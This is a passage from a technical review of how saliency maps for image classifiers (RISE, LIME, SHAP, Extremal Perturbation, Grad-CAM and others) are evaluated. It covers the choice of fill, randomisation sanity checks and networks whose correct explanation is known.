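Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of RISE's steps and alternatives to them. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. The combinations differed in how they divided the image, softened the masks, chose which parts to hide and turned the resulting scores into a map.

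They graded each map by hiding pixels in two orders, least important first and most important first. The grade is the difference between the average class probabilities in the two orders, in percentage points. A higher grade is better, because hiding unimportant pixels should leave the probability high and hiding important ones should lower it quickly. With random masks, the average grades were:

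| Masks per image | RISE formula | LIME formula | SHAP formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |

With thousands of masks, the RISE, LIME and SHAP formulas differed by less than 2 points, but with 50 masks, RISE did far better than the other two. LIME and SHAP each fit a linear model with 49 weights and a constant. Fifty masked images are barely enough to determine those 50 numbers and too few to average out the noise.

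The choice of which parts to hide also had a large effect. When each masked image had only one part hidden, every formula scored 13.3. Even with thousands of masks, the RISE formula scored only 17.8 when Pihlgren and Främling started with masks that hid very few or nearly all of the parts, compared with 25.6 for random masks. However, the grading may favour random masks because it also hides many pixels at once. A method that hides one small region at a time measures something different and could score lower as a result.

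Blending the values of neighbouring parts and dividing the image along visible edges both helped, but less than changing the number of masks and the way of choosing them. For the RISE formula, averaged over the other choices, a square grid scored 15.8 when every pixel in a part got the same value. Blending raised this to 17.8, and replacing the squares with irregular regions that follow colour boundaries raised it to 18.8.

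Pihlgren and Främling kept the fill and the number of parts fixed, so their results don't show how the fill affects the maps or whether the fork needs a finer grid. They also left out the random shifts that RISE normally applies to its masks. The study helps in choosing settings for RISE, but it doesn't measure how much the resulting maps disagree, and two settings with the same average grade can produce maps that highlight different places in the same photograph.

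### What happened when the fill looked like water

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested fills on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They used about 450 images, 60% of them for training. Their method hides one region at a time and measures how much the probability of water changes in the rest of the area that the network marked as water.

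When Schlegel and Hänsch replaced regions of radar images with the lowest value in the image, the maps generally rated land as more important than water. Water usually looks dark in radar images, so a dark patch on land resembles water and adds misleading evidence as well as hiding what was there.

Other fills gave quite different maps of the same images. When the fill was the average land value, hiding water lowered the probability of water elsewhere in some images and raised it in others. Shuffling the pixels inside each region mostly highlighted the shoreline, because it mixes land and water there but changes little in the middle of a lake.

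Three of the fills gave similar maps: the average land value, a value drawn from the region's surroundings, and a patch copied from another image. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the images are mainly land, so all three fills usually replaced a region with something that looked like land. Comparing two fills tests a highlight well only if they differ in a way that affects the network's output.

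Schlegel and Hänsch also varied the size of the regions, using squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels in 512 by 512 images. Larger squares gave larger scores because they changed more of the image. They also mixed land and water, so a narrow river's score could depend on how much of the bank a square covered. Comparing rankings across patch sizes is therefore safer than comparing raw scores.

They then replaced regions of 44 test images in order of importance and tracked how well the network still found the water. No single fill gave the most faithful maps in every kind of scene. With the lowest-value fill, replacing the regions rated most important had little effect at first, which suggests the maps had ranked the wrong regions highest. With the average land value as the fill, accuracy fell quickly in some scenes and slowly in others.

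The study did not include RISE, and its network only had to separate water from land. A photograph classifier with 1,000 classes may respond differently, and a grey fill is less likely to resemble one particular class. But the flood maps show that a fill resembling one of the classes can reverse a map's meaning.

### Should these methods be used at all?

Brunke and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods are unreliable and "should not be used in practice". They base this partly on experiments in which the choice of fill changed which of two maps scored better. The later studies support their concern about fill, but not a general ban on these methods.

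The convergence problem is often manageable, because a user can measure the noise, add masks or change the keep probability. The goldfish map converged after such a change. The results from Pihlgren and Främling also suggest that with several thousand random masks, the choice between the RISE, LIME and SHAP formulas has little effect on the grade.

Fill dependence is harder to fix, because no fill has proved neutral for every network and image. One map at default settings is therefore weak evidence about a network. A highlight that stays in place across several seeds, grids and clearly different fills deserves more confidence, although the network may simply be responding to all the masked images in the same way. If the highlight moves, the table lists which setting to suspect and which run to try next.

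| Symptom | Likely setting | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The highlight moves when only the random seed changes | Too few masks | RISE with four times as many masks |
| The map stays nearly flat, and the image contains several similar objects | Keep probability too high | RISE at p = 0.1 |
| The map misses an object that the network recognises only in context | Keep probability too low | RISE at p = 0.8 or higher |
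| The highlight is much wider than the object | Grid too coarse or mask area too large | A finer grid with more masks, or a smaller mask area |
| The highlight moves when the fill changes | Fill | The same masks with average colour, blur and local average |
| Masked images often get unrelated labels, such as "maze" | Fill or sharp mask edges | Blur or softer masks, or a vision transformer with the hidden patches left out if that is the network in question |

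## Checking that the map depends on the trained network: randomisation tests

A highlight can stay in place across seeds, grids and fills and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. An edge detector, for example, gives repeatable results but uses only the image. Randomisation tests check for such maps by destroying what the network has learned, drawing the map again and measuring how much the map has changed.

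Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests. One replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other retrains the network on shuffled labels.

### Randomising the weights

The lower layers of an image classifier respond to simple features such as edges, the higher layers combine these into parts of objects, and the top layer turns the result into class scores. The main version of the weight test works from the top down:

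1. Draw the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values and draw the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and repeat until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

Randomising a network's weights should change its saliency map. For example, if a two-pixel image has the class score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), which changes with the weights.

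Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They measured similarity with rank correlation, SSIM and a comparison of edge directions in small patches of the two maps. To calibrate these measures, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero every time. But two maps of the same photograph can share its outlines, which noise lacks, so even a map that depends heavily on the network may score above zero.

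The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomised, so those methods passed. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map. For one network, which estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, the Guided Backprop map of an X-ray looked virtually the same after every weight had been randomised.

Grad-CAM passed the test, but that result depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps after randomisation were about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which probably raises their SSIM even when the highlighted region moves.

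### Maps that keep their look but lose their signs

Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values, but when they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

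This happens because both methods multiply the gradient by the image, or by its difference from a blank one. Take four pixels, two of them black background and two of them part of a bright digit:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Trained gradient | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Trained map (gradient × brightness) | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Random gradient | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
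| Random map (gradient × brightness) | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |

The two maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, because the black pixels get zero whatever the gradient is. But pixel 3 supports the class in one map and opposes it in the other, and software that colours a map by absolute value hides this reversal.

### Retraining on shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. This network had memorised its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps of test images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels.

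Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more broken up. Guided Backprop maps changed too, but one still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients maps again kept the shape of the digit, though many of their values changed sign. Someone who saw only these maps could easily mistake them for explanations of a working network.

The label test gives weaker evidence about maps of photographs because it used only the small pictures of digits and clothing. It also takes more computation than the weight test because it requires training a new network.

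### Why random networks can draw outlines

Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to explain why the maps resemble the output of an edge detector. The network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect that pixel to a positive response.

In an evenly grey area, all nine filter responses are the same. Either all the weights count towards the gradient or none do, so every pixel in the area gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some responses are positive and others are not, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. An outline can therefore appear in the map even if the filter weights are random. Something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

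A saliency map that resembles the edges in a photograph isn't necessarily wrong, because a trained network may well rely on the edges of an object. A randomisation test can distinguish a map that depends on what the network learned from one that only traces edges in the image, which comparing the map with the photograph cannot do.

### The check on Extremal Perturbation

The study did not test RISE or Extremal Perturbation. Its appendix includes a figure for Meaningful Perturbation, but the list of methods that passed and failed omits it.

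Fong and colleagues ran the weight test on Extremal Perturbation themselves, using VGG16 and photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and an Irish terrier. They searched for masks covering 5, 10 and 20% of the image, and used the hybrid version of the method instead of the preservation version they used elsewhere. They judged the results by eye.

Randomising the network from the top down made the masks begin to look random only at conv5_1 or conv4_1, when six to nine of VGG16's 16 layers had random weights. Randomising one layer at a time made the masks look random at around conv5_1 or fc6, the lowest of the three fully connected layers at the top.

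Their explanation is that the lower layers still detected the object. After each round of randomisation, they computed the saliency map for whichever output was highest. When only the fully connected layers are randomised, that output is a random mixture of features from trained layers, and those features still describe the bird or the dog.

A rough calculation supports this. If the top layer has random weights, the logits for 1,000 classes behave much like 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, and the highest is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen output therefore responds strongly to the features in this image. To keep that output high, a mask has to preserve those features, which usually means keeping the object. The mask can correctly explain the half-randomised network even though the output no longer has anything to do with "junco".

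The same supplement shows RISE maps of the junco photograph during randomisation, beside gradient and Grad-CAM maps. The comparison uses one photograph and no similarity scores, so it gives little basis for judging RISE in general.

### A trap when testing RISE

RISE could appear to fail the test because of its masks. A fully randomised network may give almost the same score to every masked image, so its map mainly shows the coverage of the masks. If the software uses the same masks for both networks, as TorchRay does with its fixed seed, the trained network's map contains the same coverage pattern.

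How much this matters depends on the strength of the trained map. Let s be the standard deviation of the real differences in that map and n the standard deviation of its coverage pattern. If the two are unrelated and there is no other noise, its correlation with the randomised map is

n / √(n² + s²)

For 8,000 masks and an average score of 0.9, n is about 0.007. If the real differences in the trained map are 0.02, its correlation with the randomised map would be 0.32. If they are only 0.005, the correlation rises to 0.80, and the map seems not to depend on the network. With new masks for each network, the expected correlation is zero in both cases.

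Angelakis tested RISE on a fully randomised vision transformer, using 28 medical images. The numbers below compare the maps before and after randomisation:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

By cosine, RISE depends least on the trained weights and Integrated Gradients most. By overlap, the order reverses, with RISE at the chance level of about 0.10 and Integrated Gradients at more than twice that. Angelakis calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all the measures, but these numbers support that only for cosine and a fourth measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the maps as probability distributions.

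The cosine of 0.999 may come from both networks producing nearly flat maps, which have a high cosine even when they are unrelated. A repeated coverage pattern seems a less likely cause, because it should also have raised the rank correlation and the overlap.

If that is right, the low overlap is not strong evidence in RISE's favour either. The ranking of pixels in a flat map is mostly noise, so it would also change between two runs on the same trained network. Printing the range of the scores and repeating RISE on the trained network would test this explanation.

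If the randomised network's scores are constant, HiPe's map would be blank, because HiPe adds up drops in the score. Extremal Perturbation would have no score to improve, so the area penalty alone would shape the mask. In each case, researchers should check the randomised network's output before interpreting the map.

### Do perturbation methods escape the problem?

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, includes the claim that perturbation methods avoid these problems. This is true of RISE and HiPe in a narrow sense. They use the image only to make masked copies, then build the map from the masks and the network's scores for those copies. They have no backward pass that could copy the photograph's outlines into the map, as Guided Backprop's does.

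A random network's score can still depend on the photograph. Suppose a white plate stands on a dark table, and we hide parts of the image by filling them with black. Hiding the plate changes the pixel values far more than hiding the table, so it may also change a random network's score more. The plate could then stand out in the maps both before and after randomisation. Both maps would be correct, but we could learn little from the highlight about what training added.

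The claim is weaker for Extremal Perturbation, which uses gradients to search for a mask and favours smooth, compact ones. In the VGG16 check, its masks can remain on the object even when much of the network is randomised.

Recent results for a similar method are more encouraging. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduce SEAMS, which uses gradient descent to search for a small region that preserves a chosen output. Its maps can look like an edge detector's, so they randomised all the weights and repeated the search on 100 ImageNet photographs. The masks from before and after randomisation had an average Pearson correlation of 0.278 and an IoU of 0.042.

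In the same study, Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the search on one trained network with different random seeds, and the resulting masks had correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks from two different trained networks, a vision transformer and a convolutional network, had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.33. Randomising the weights changed the masks far more than repeating the search did, and about as much as switching to another trained network.

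The remaining correlation of 0.278 is well above zero. Part of it could come from a shared bias towards the centre of the image, or from objects that stand out to any network. Comparing masks of different photographs would show how much the centre bias contributes.

Even a clear pass does not rule out false highlights caused by masking the image. The network classified the partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle because of what it had learned about crosswords, and a random network would not respond that way. A map made entirely of these false highlights would therefore change when the weights are randomised, and would pass the test.

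### When the test blames the method unfairly

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) object in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. Channels that respond strongly to an image are likely to contribute strongly to the output even if the layers above them are random.

Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and each feeds into the output through a random weight drawn from the same bell curve. The stronger channel makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. If that channel responds to the junco's head, a faithful map should usually still highlight the head. Fong and colleagues gave much the same reason for their masks.

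The objection applies mainly to partial randomisation, because no trained activations are left once every layer is random. It therefore does not explain why Guided Backprop's maps survived full randomisation, although random filters can still respond to edges. Testing the fully randomised network first avoids much of the problem, and randomising layer by layer can then help locate the cause of a surprising result.

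Binder and colleagues also show that uninformative maps can do very well on the test. A method that returned new random noise each time would seem highly sensitive to the weights, because its map would change completely. They conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods.

A newer result shows that the test can diverge widely from other measures of quality. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) tested SplitLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards and divides it among the neurons of each layer according to their contributions. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG16, the rank correlation between the SplitLRP maps from before and after was about 1.00.

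One version of SplitLRP nevertheless scored 0.296 in a test that removed pixels in order of importance, close to the best method's 0.317. A higher score means the class score fell faster. A map can therefore identify pixels that matter to the network while hardly using the network's last layers.

Zimmermann and Loho trace the insensitivity to the way SplitLRP splits the network into two parts with only non-negative weights. Values grow so large in these parts that changes in the last layers have little effect. This is a fault in the method, and more than the surviving structure that Binder and colleagues describe. Zimmermann and Loho are less convincing when they take the low similarity of their other methods' maps as proof that those maps reflect the network's actual decision process, since random noise would also have low similarity.

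The calculation behind a map can also change without the change showing in the map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats each method that works backwards through the network as a distribution over paths from the output to the pixels, and measures how far two such distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no paths in common).

The paths changed greatly as soon as the top layer was randomised, but this change disappeared when the method combined all the paths into one value per pixel. For one LRP rule on a vision transformer, the maps before and after full randomisation still had a rank correlation of 0.454, ignoring signs. *Playing the Network Backward* rightly still counts this as a failure of the map, because someone who has only the picture cannot recover the lost information.

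### When the pictures leave the network no choice

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the pictures in the original tests confound the results. In a picture of a handwritten zero on a black background, only the digit contains information. A network trained on correct labels has to use it, and so does one that has memorised shuffled labels, so similar maps could be correct for both. They found, using simple tasks they designed, that some of the earlier conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the saliency methods.

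The solution is to use images in which two networks should rely on different regions. For example, if every image contains a fork and a cup, one network can be trained to identify the fork and the other the cup. A good method should then give clearly different maps for the two networks on the same image. This is a fairer test than randomising the weights of a digit classifier, but it requires training networks for the purpose.

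The objection is a weaker defence of Guided Backprop on cluttered photographs or X-rays, where a network could use many parts of the image. A trained network and a random one are very unlikely to use exactly the same fine detail in all these images.

Results can also vary with the network and the class. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the tests to three object detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each object and name it. It tested Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and versions of both that average over noisy copies of the image. The outcome depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. One detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed with few problems with all four methods. The maps' sensitivity to randomisation also differed between classes.

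This is a reason to run the test on the network in question instead of relying on a list of approved methods. It does not show that Guided Backprop is safe for detectors in general.

### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages each map over several noisy copies of the image before comparing it, so random speckle affects the similarity score less. Efficient MPRT measures how complex a map is, using the entropy of its values, and checks whether the complexity rises when the whole network is randomised, so it doesn't need to compare two maps.

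Efficient MPRT makes sense for methods whose maps turn from a clear shape into noise when the network is randomised. It works poorly for Extremal Perturbation because the user fixes the area of the mask. A mask that keeps 10% of the image is about 10% ones and 90% zeros, whether it covers the fork or a random piece of wall. Its entropy hardly changes, so Extremal Perturbation could fail the test even if the mask moved across the whole image.

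RISE's result would depend on how its map is scaled. Stretching a nearly flat map to the range 0 to 1 turns slight noise into a complex pattern, and RISE could pass the test for that reason alone. With either repair, it is still necessary to look at the raw scores.

### Changing the input instead of the weights

The opposite test changes the network in a way that should not change the map. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted a second network to cancel it out. The two networks then give the same scores for corresponding images and respond in the same way to small changes. Gradient maps were the same for both networks, but maps from several other methods differed. For Integrated Gradients, whether the map changed depended on the choice of blank image.

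The fill plays that role in perturbation methods. Let f be the original network, and let the second network subtract a constant c from its input before doing the same calculation. If RISE hides parts of the shifted image by setting them to zero, the second network's score is

f(m × (x + c) − c) = f(m × x − (1 − m) × c)

The original network would give this score if the fill were −c instead of zero. The two RISE maps can therefore differ even though the two networks behave identically on corresponding images.

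If c is the same for every pixel, HiPe's usual fill avoids the problem because the average colour of each block shifts with the image. Blur behaves the same way, except possibly at the borders. For RISE, the solution is to shift the fill by c as well. If a RISE map changes in this test, the change shows that the map depends on the fill and is not evidence of a fault in the network.

### Running the test on one highlight

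Published tests mostly compare whole maps, but the question is usually whether one highlight, such as the patch of tablecloth beside the fork, depends on training. A modified version of the weight test answers this more directly:

1. Run the method at least twice on the trained network, with different seeds for RISE or different starting masks for Extremal Perturbation. The similarity between these maps is the highest that the test can reasonably expect.
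2. Make 19 copies of the network with entirely random weights, and check that their scores vary between masked images.
3. Draw a map for each copy with the same class, fill and settings, but with new masks for RISE.
4. In each map, subtract the average value outside the highlighted region from the average value inside it, and divide by the standard deviation of the whole map.
5. Compare the trained network's result with the 19 others.

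If training had no effect on the highlight, the trained network would have a one in 20 chance of scoring highest. This holds only if someone chose the region without looking at the trained network's map, for example by outlining the tablecloth by hand. A region taken from that map's peak would favour the trained network. Choosing the region on one RISE run and measuring it on another reduces the effect of noise but does not remove this bias.

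If the tablecloth stands out just as strongly in most of the random copies, the highlight is not evidence that the network learned to associate tables with forks. The photograph's contrast, the fill or the method alone may produce it. If a method's maps stay the same after randomisation for all kinds of images, even though the network's outputs change, the method is unfit for debugging any network, because it could not show the effect of a bad training set or of a repair.

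If the highlight appears only for the trained network, training contributed to it. The network may rely on the tablecloth, or it may have learned to treat a black square on a tablecloth as something else. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and a highlight on the fork itself would be just as ambiguous.

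## Trying the method on networks whose correct explanation is known

A map can depend on training and still be wrong, and for an ordinary network there is no known correct map to compare it with. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, that even a sensible-looking map is ambiguous. The network and the method may both be sound, or both may have failed, with the method's errors hiding the network's.

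Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing in advance which evidence the network uses, either by setting its weights by hand or by planting a cue in its training data. If the map then misses that evidence, the error must come from the method, including its settings and fill, rather than from the network.

### A model that adds up pixels

In the simplest example, Cooper and colleagues used the sum of pixel values in place of a network. Each pixel contributes its own brightness, so with a black fill the correct map is the image itself, here a small or large bright spot.

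To work out what RISE should produce here, suppose the spot has a total brightness of T, lies inside one RISE cell and is surrounded by black, and every mask value is 0 or 1. Masks that keep a pixel in that cell also keep the spot, so the pixel gets a value of T. Only half of the masks that keep a pixel outside it also keep the spot, so that pixel gets T/2. For both spots, the map is a bright square as wide as the cell, about 37 pixels. Soft mask edges and random shifts turn the square into a smooth blob.

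With 8,000 masks, the sampling noise is about 0.01T, a fiftieth of the contrast between the square and its surroundings, so more masks would hardly improve the map. HiPe's blocks shrink from 64 to 8 pixels in an image of this size, so they can get much closer to the size of either spot. This fits Cooper and colleagues' judgement that HiPe's maps were better.

RISE still highlights the right place, and its map is correct by its own definition, but the test shows that the map's detail is limited. The test is also very easy, because a sum has no redundant evidence, needs no context and cannot mistake a pattern of black squares for a crossword.

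### A network with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a more realistic network in *AttributionLab* and chose all its weights themselves. The input images contain patches of several colours on a dark grey background. The first layers detect the chosen colours and later layers count the pixels of each. The logit for "red", for example, is the number of red pixels, each of which counts equally.

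They graded maps by precision, the share of the map's total value that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. A method failed if the harmonic mean of the two was below 0.5. For example, if 10% of an image's pixels are relevant and a mask keeps 20% of the image, including all the relevant pixels, the mask has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and a harmonic mean of 0.67.

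Extremal Perturbation passed when Zhang and colleagues considered only evidence in favour of the class. Its recall was high but its precision was low, because the masks also included irrelevant pixels. This is partly due to the method's design, since a mask larger than the evidence must include other pixels. The main tests did not include RISE.

Zhang and colleagues did include occlusion, which passed when the fill was the background grey (20 on a scale of 0 to 255) but failed when it was black. The part of the network that counts pixels ignores both colours, so the choice of fill should have made no difference. However, they also built in an unpredictable response to any colour outside the design, to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images. This response presumably spoiled the maps made with the black fill. If so, a fill only 20 levels from the background grey was enough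 to produce a masked-image effect.

### RISE on invented birds

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, tested RISE on trained networks, including a vision transformer. They drew 50,500 pictures by computer of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could then draw the same bird without its beak and measure how far the class score fell. The training images included birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak was not a new kind of input.

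This design measures the network's evidence instead of fixing it in advance. Hesse and colleagues added up each map's values within each of the five parts, then compared the resulting order of the parts with the order of the score drops. For RISE, the average rank correlation was 0.58 on the vision transformer, 0.46 on VGG16 and only 0.12 on ResNet-50. The 0.58 was the highest for any combination of method and network in the study.

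Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, also covers whether a map finds all the important parts and whether it changes with the class:

| | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on both convolutional networks but better on the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse methods such as RISE miss parts because the parts are small.

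The comparison is also not quite fair to RISE. Removing one part at a time gives little weight to redundant evidence, which RISE still highlights. In addition, the networks had trained on birds without beaks but not on birds behind dimmed patches. These problems affect all three networks, so they don't explain by themselves why ResNet-50 did so badly. ResNet-50 may react more strongly to the patches, but the study did not test this. The study also did not include Extremal Perturbation or HiPe.

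### Making sure the network uses the planted cue

High accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses all the evidence its designers intended. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to separate two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge. It reached 100% accuracy. It was still always right when they showed it only the edge shapes, but did no better than guessing when they showed it only the central ones. A saliency map that left out the central shape would have been correct. The same thing can happen with larger datasets, though training on two images is an extreme case.

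Three older studies planted cues in photographs. None tested RISE or Extremal Perturbation, but they show how hard it is to be sure what the correct map is.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy. They defined the correct map as one that marks the whole background and none of the animal, and compared the maps from 15 methods with it. Structural similarity (SSIM) to the correct map was 0.59 for LIME, 0.58 for KernelSHAP and at most 0.70 for any method.

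They also used a more lenient standard, on which all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and concluded that the methods could identify the background cue. But this standard weights the correct map by the method's own map of the empty background, so the score partly measures how well the method's own maps match each other. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.98 on the lenient standard and 0.075 on the strict one.

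The strict standard also has a deeper problem, which is that a map that highlighted a dog could have been right. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same data and found that it also achieved high accuracy on the animals alone. The animals were therefore sufficient evidence, as were the backgrounds.

Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original evidence useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and gave each photograph a random label, so the bird no longer predicted the label. They then chose one of the two labels and altered part of every photograph that had it, for example by adding a watermark or changing the colour of a strip. Apart from luck, a network could beat 50% accuracy on new photographs only by using the alteration. With 200 test photographs, the chance of reaching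 95% by luck is less than 1 in 10^43. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 did better than 95%.

A correct map of such a network should put all its weight on the area where the alteration can appear. SHAP came closest of the five methods tested, putting 69% of its weight there on average. The area covered 40% of the image on average, so an evenly spread map would have put about 40% of its weight there.

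This measure would underrate RISE, which gives irrelevant pixels the average score instead of zero. If a RISE map has a value of 1 on a cue that fills a tenth of the image and 0.5 everywhere else, only 18% of its total falls on the cue, even though the map is correct. Comparing the highest-scoring pixels avoids this problem.

The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can label a photograph by the lack of a watermark, but LIME finds evidence by hiding parts of the photograph, which does not create the missing mark. RISE, Extremal Perturbation and HiPe also work this way, so they should have the same difficulty.

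Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared two networks so that they didn't need one correct map. They made 100,000 images by pasting objects of 10 kinds into scenes of 10 kinds, then trained one network to classify the object and the other to classify the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to chance, while the second lost no accuracy. A good method should therefore give the object more weight in its maps of the first network than in its maps of the second.

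Of the six saliency methods Yang and Kim tested, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the networks, while Guided Backprop tended to give the object similar weight in both. They also designed dog-shaped patches that barely changed a network's output when added to a scene. In over 80% of cases, every method except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave the area much more weight once the dog was there. A saliency method can therefore highlight an eye-catching object that barely affects the prediction.

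### Confirming a suspicion is easier than finding a surprise

In all these studies, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know the cue. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class.

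They first checked that each network used its cue by adding the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counting how often it switched to the cue's class. A network counted as relying on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then used SSIM to compare maps from four gradient methods with a correct map that marks only the cue. For the tag in hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, so someone who already suspected the tag could often confirm it. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the user knew about it.

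False alarms were a serious problem. In the dog photographs, the similarity (SSIM) between plain gradient maps and the tag-only map was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, which ignored it. Large areas that are nearly blank in both maps can raise SSIM, so these scores may overstate how strongly the tag stood out. Even so, they provide no evidence that a gradient map could tell the two kinds of network apart.

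Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from the two kinds of network on images without the cue, to imitate a user who has only such images. For the tag, three of the methods gave similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, while Guided Backprop gave 0.64 to 0.75. They conclude that the maps would not reliably alert anyone to the cue. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but maps from two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much. Comparing such networks would show whether the cue made any difference.

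They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a network for use. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for the normal network and 3 for the one with the planted cue, whether or not participants knew about possible cues. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty network knew what to look for and used TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept affects a class.

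In the earlier study with skies and bamboo, Adebayo and colleagues found somewhat better results among 54 people who judged networks that classify dog breeds. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating fell from 4 for a normal network to 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it stayed at 3. The results may have been better in this study because a background is hard to overlook.

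These studies did not use maps from RISE, Extremal Perturbation or HiPe, so perturbation methods might do better. But they face the same limit, because no map can highlight a hospital tag in an image that doesn't contain one. Once someone suspects a tag, they can compare the network's scores with and without it, as Zhou and colleagues note. Saliency maps are most useful for finding cues that nobody suspects, but the evidence for them is weakest for that use.

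### Do the results carry over to the real network?

A planted cue may be much simpler than natural evidence. A watermark looks the same in every image, while forks vary in shape, angle and lighting. Yang and Kim accept that success on their images doesn't guarantee success on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones.

Failure on a network whose correct explanation is known is a good reason to distrust a method if the failure would also occur in the real case. Occlusion failed on the colour-counting network with a black fill, but this is little evidence about how it would perform on photographs with a different fill. A failed test therefore counts against the method with the settings tested, not necessarily against the method in general.

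Making the test more realistic may matter less than expected. Hesse and colleagues also tried real backgrounds and textured bird parts, and their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. The kind of cue matters more, as the difference between the hospital tag and the blurred background shows. To check a highlight on a small object, the test should use a small object as its cue.

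Random labels and the switching test largely address the concern that the network may not use the cue as intended, but they don't show which aspect of the cue it uses. A network trained to detect a watermark might respond to only one letter of the watermark, and a map that marked just that letter would be correct.

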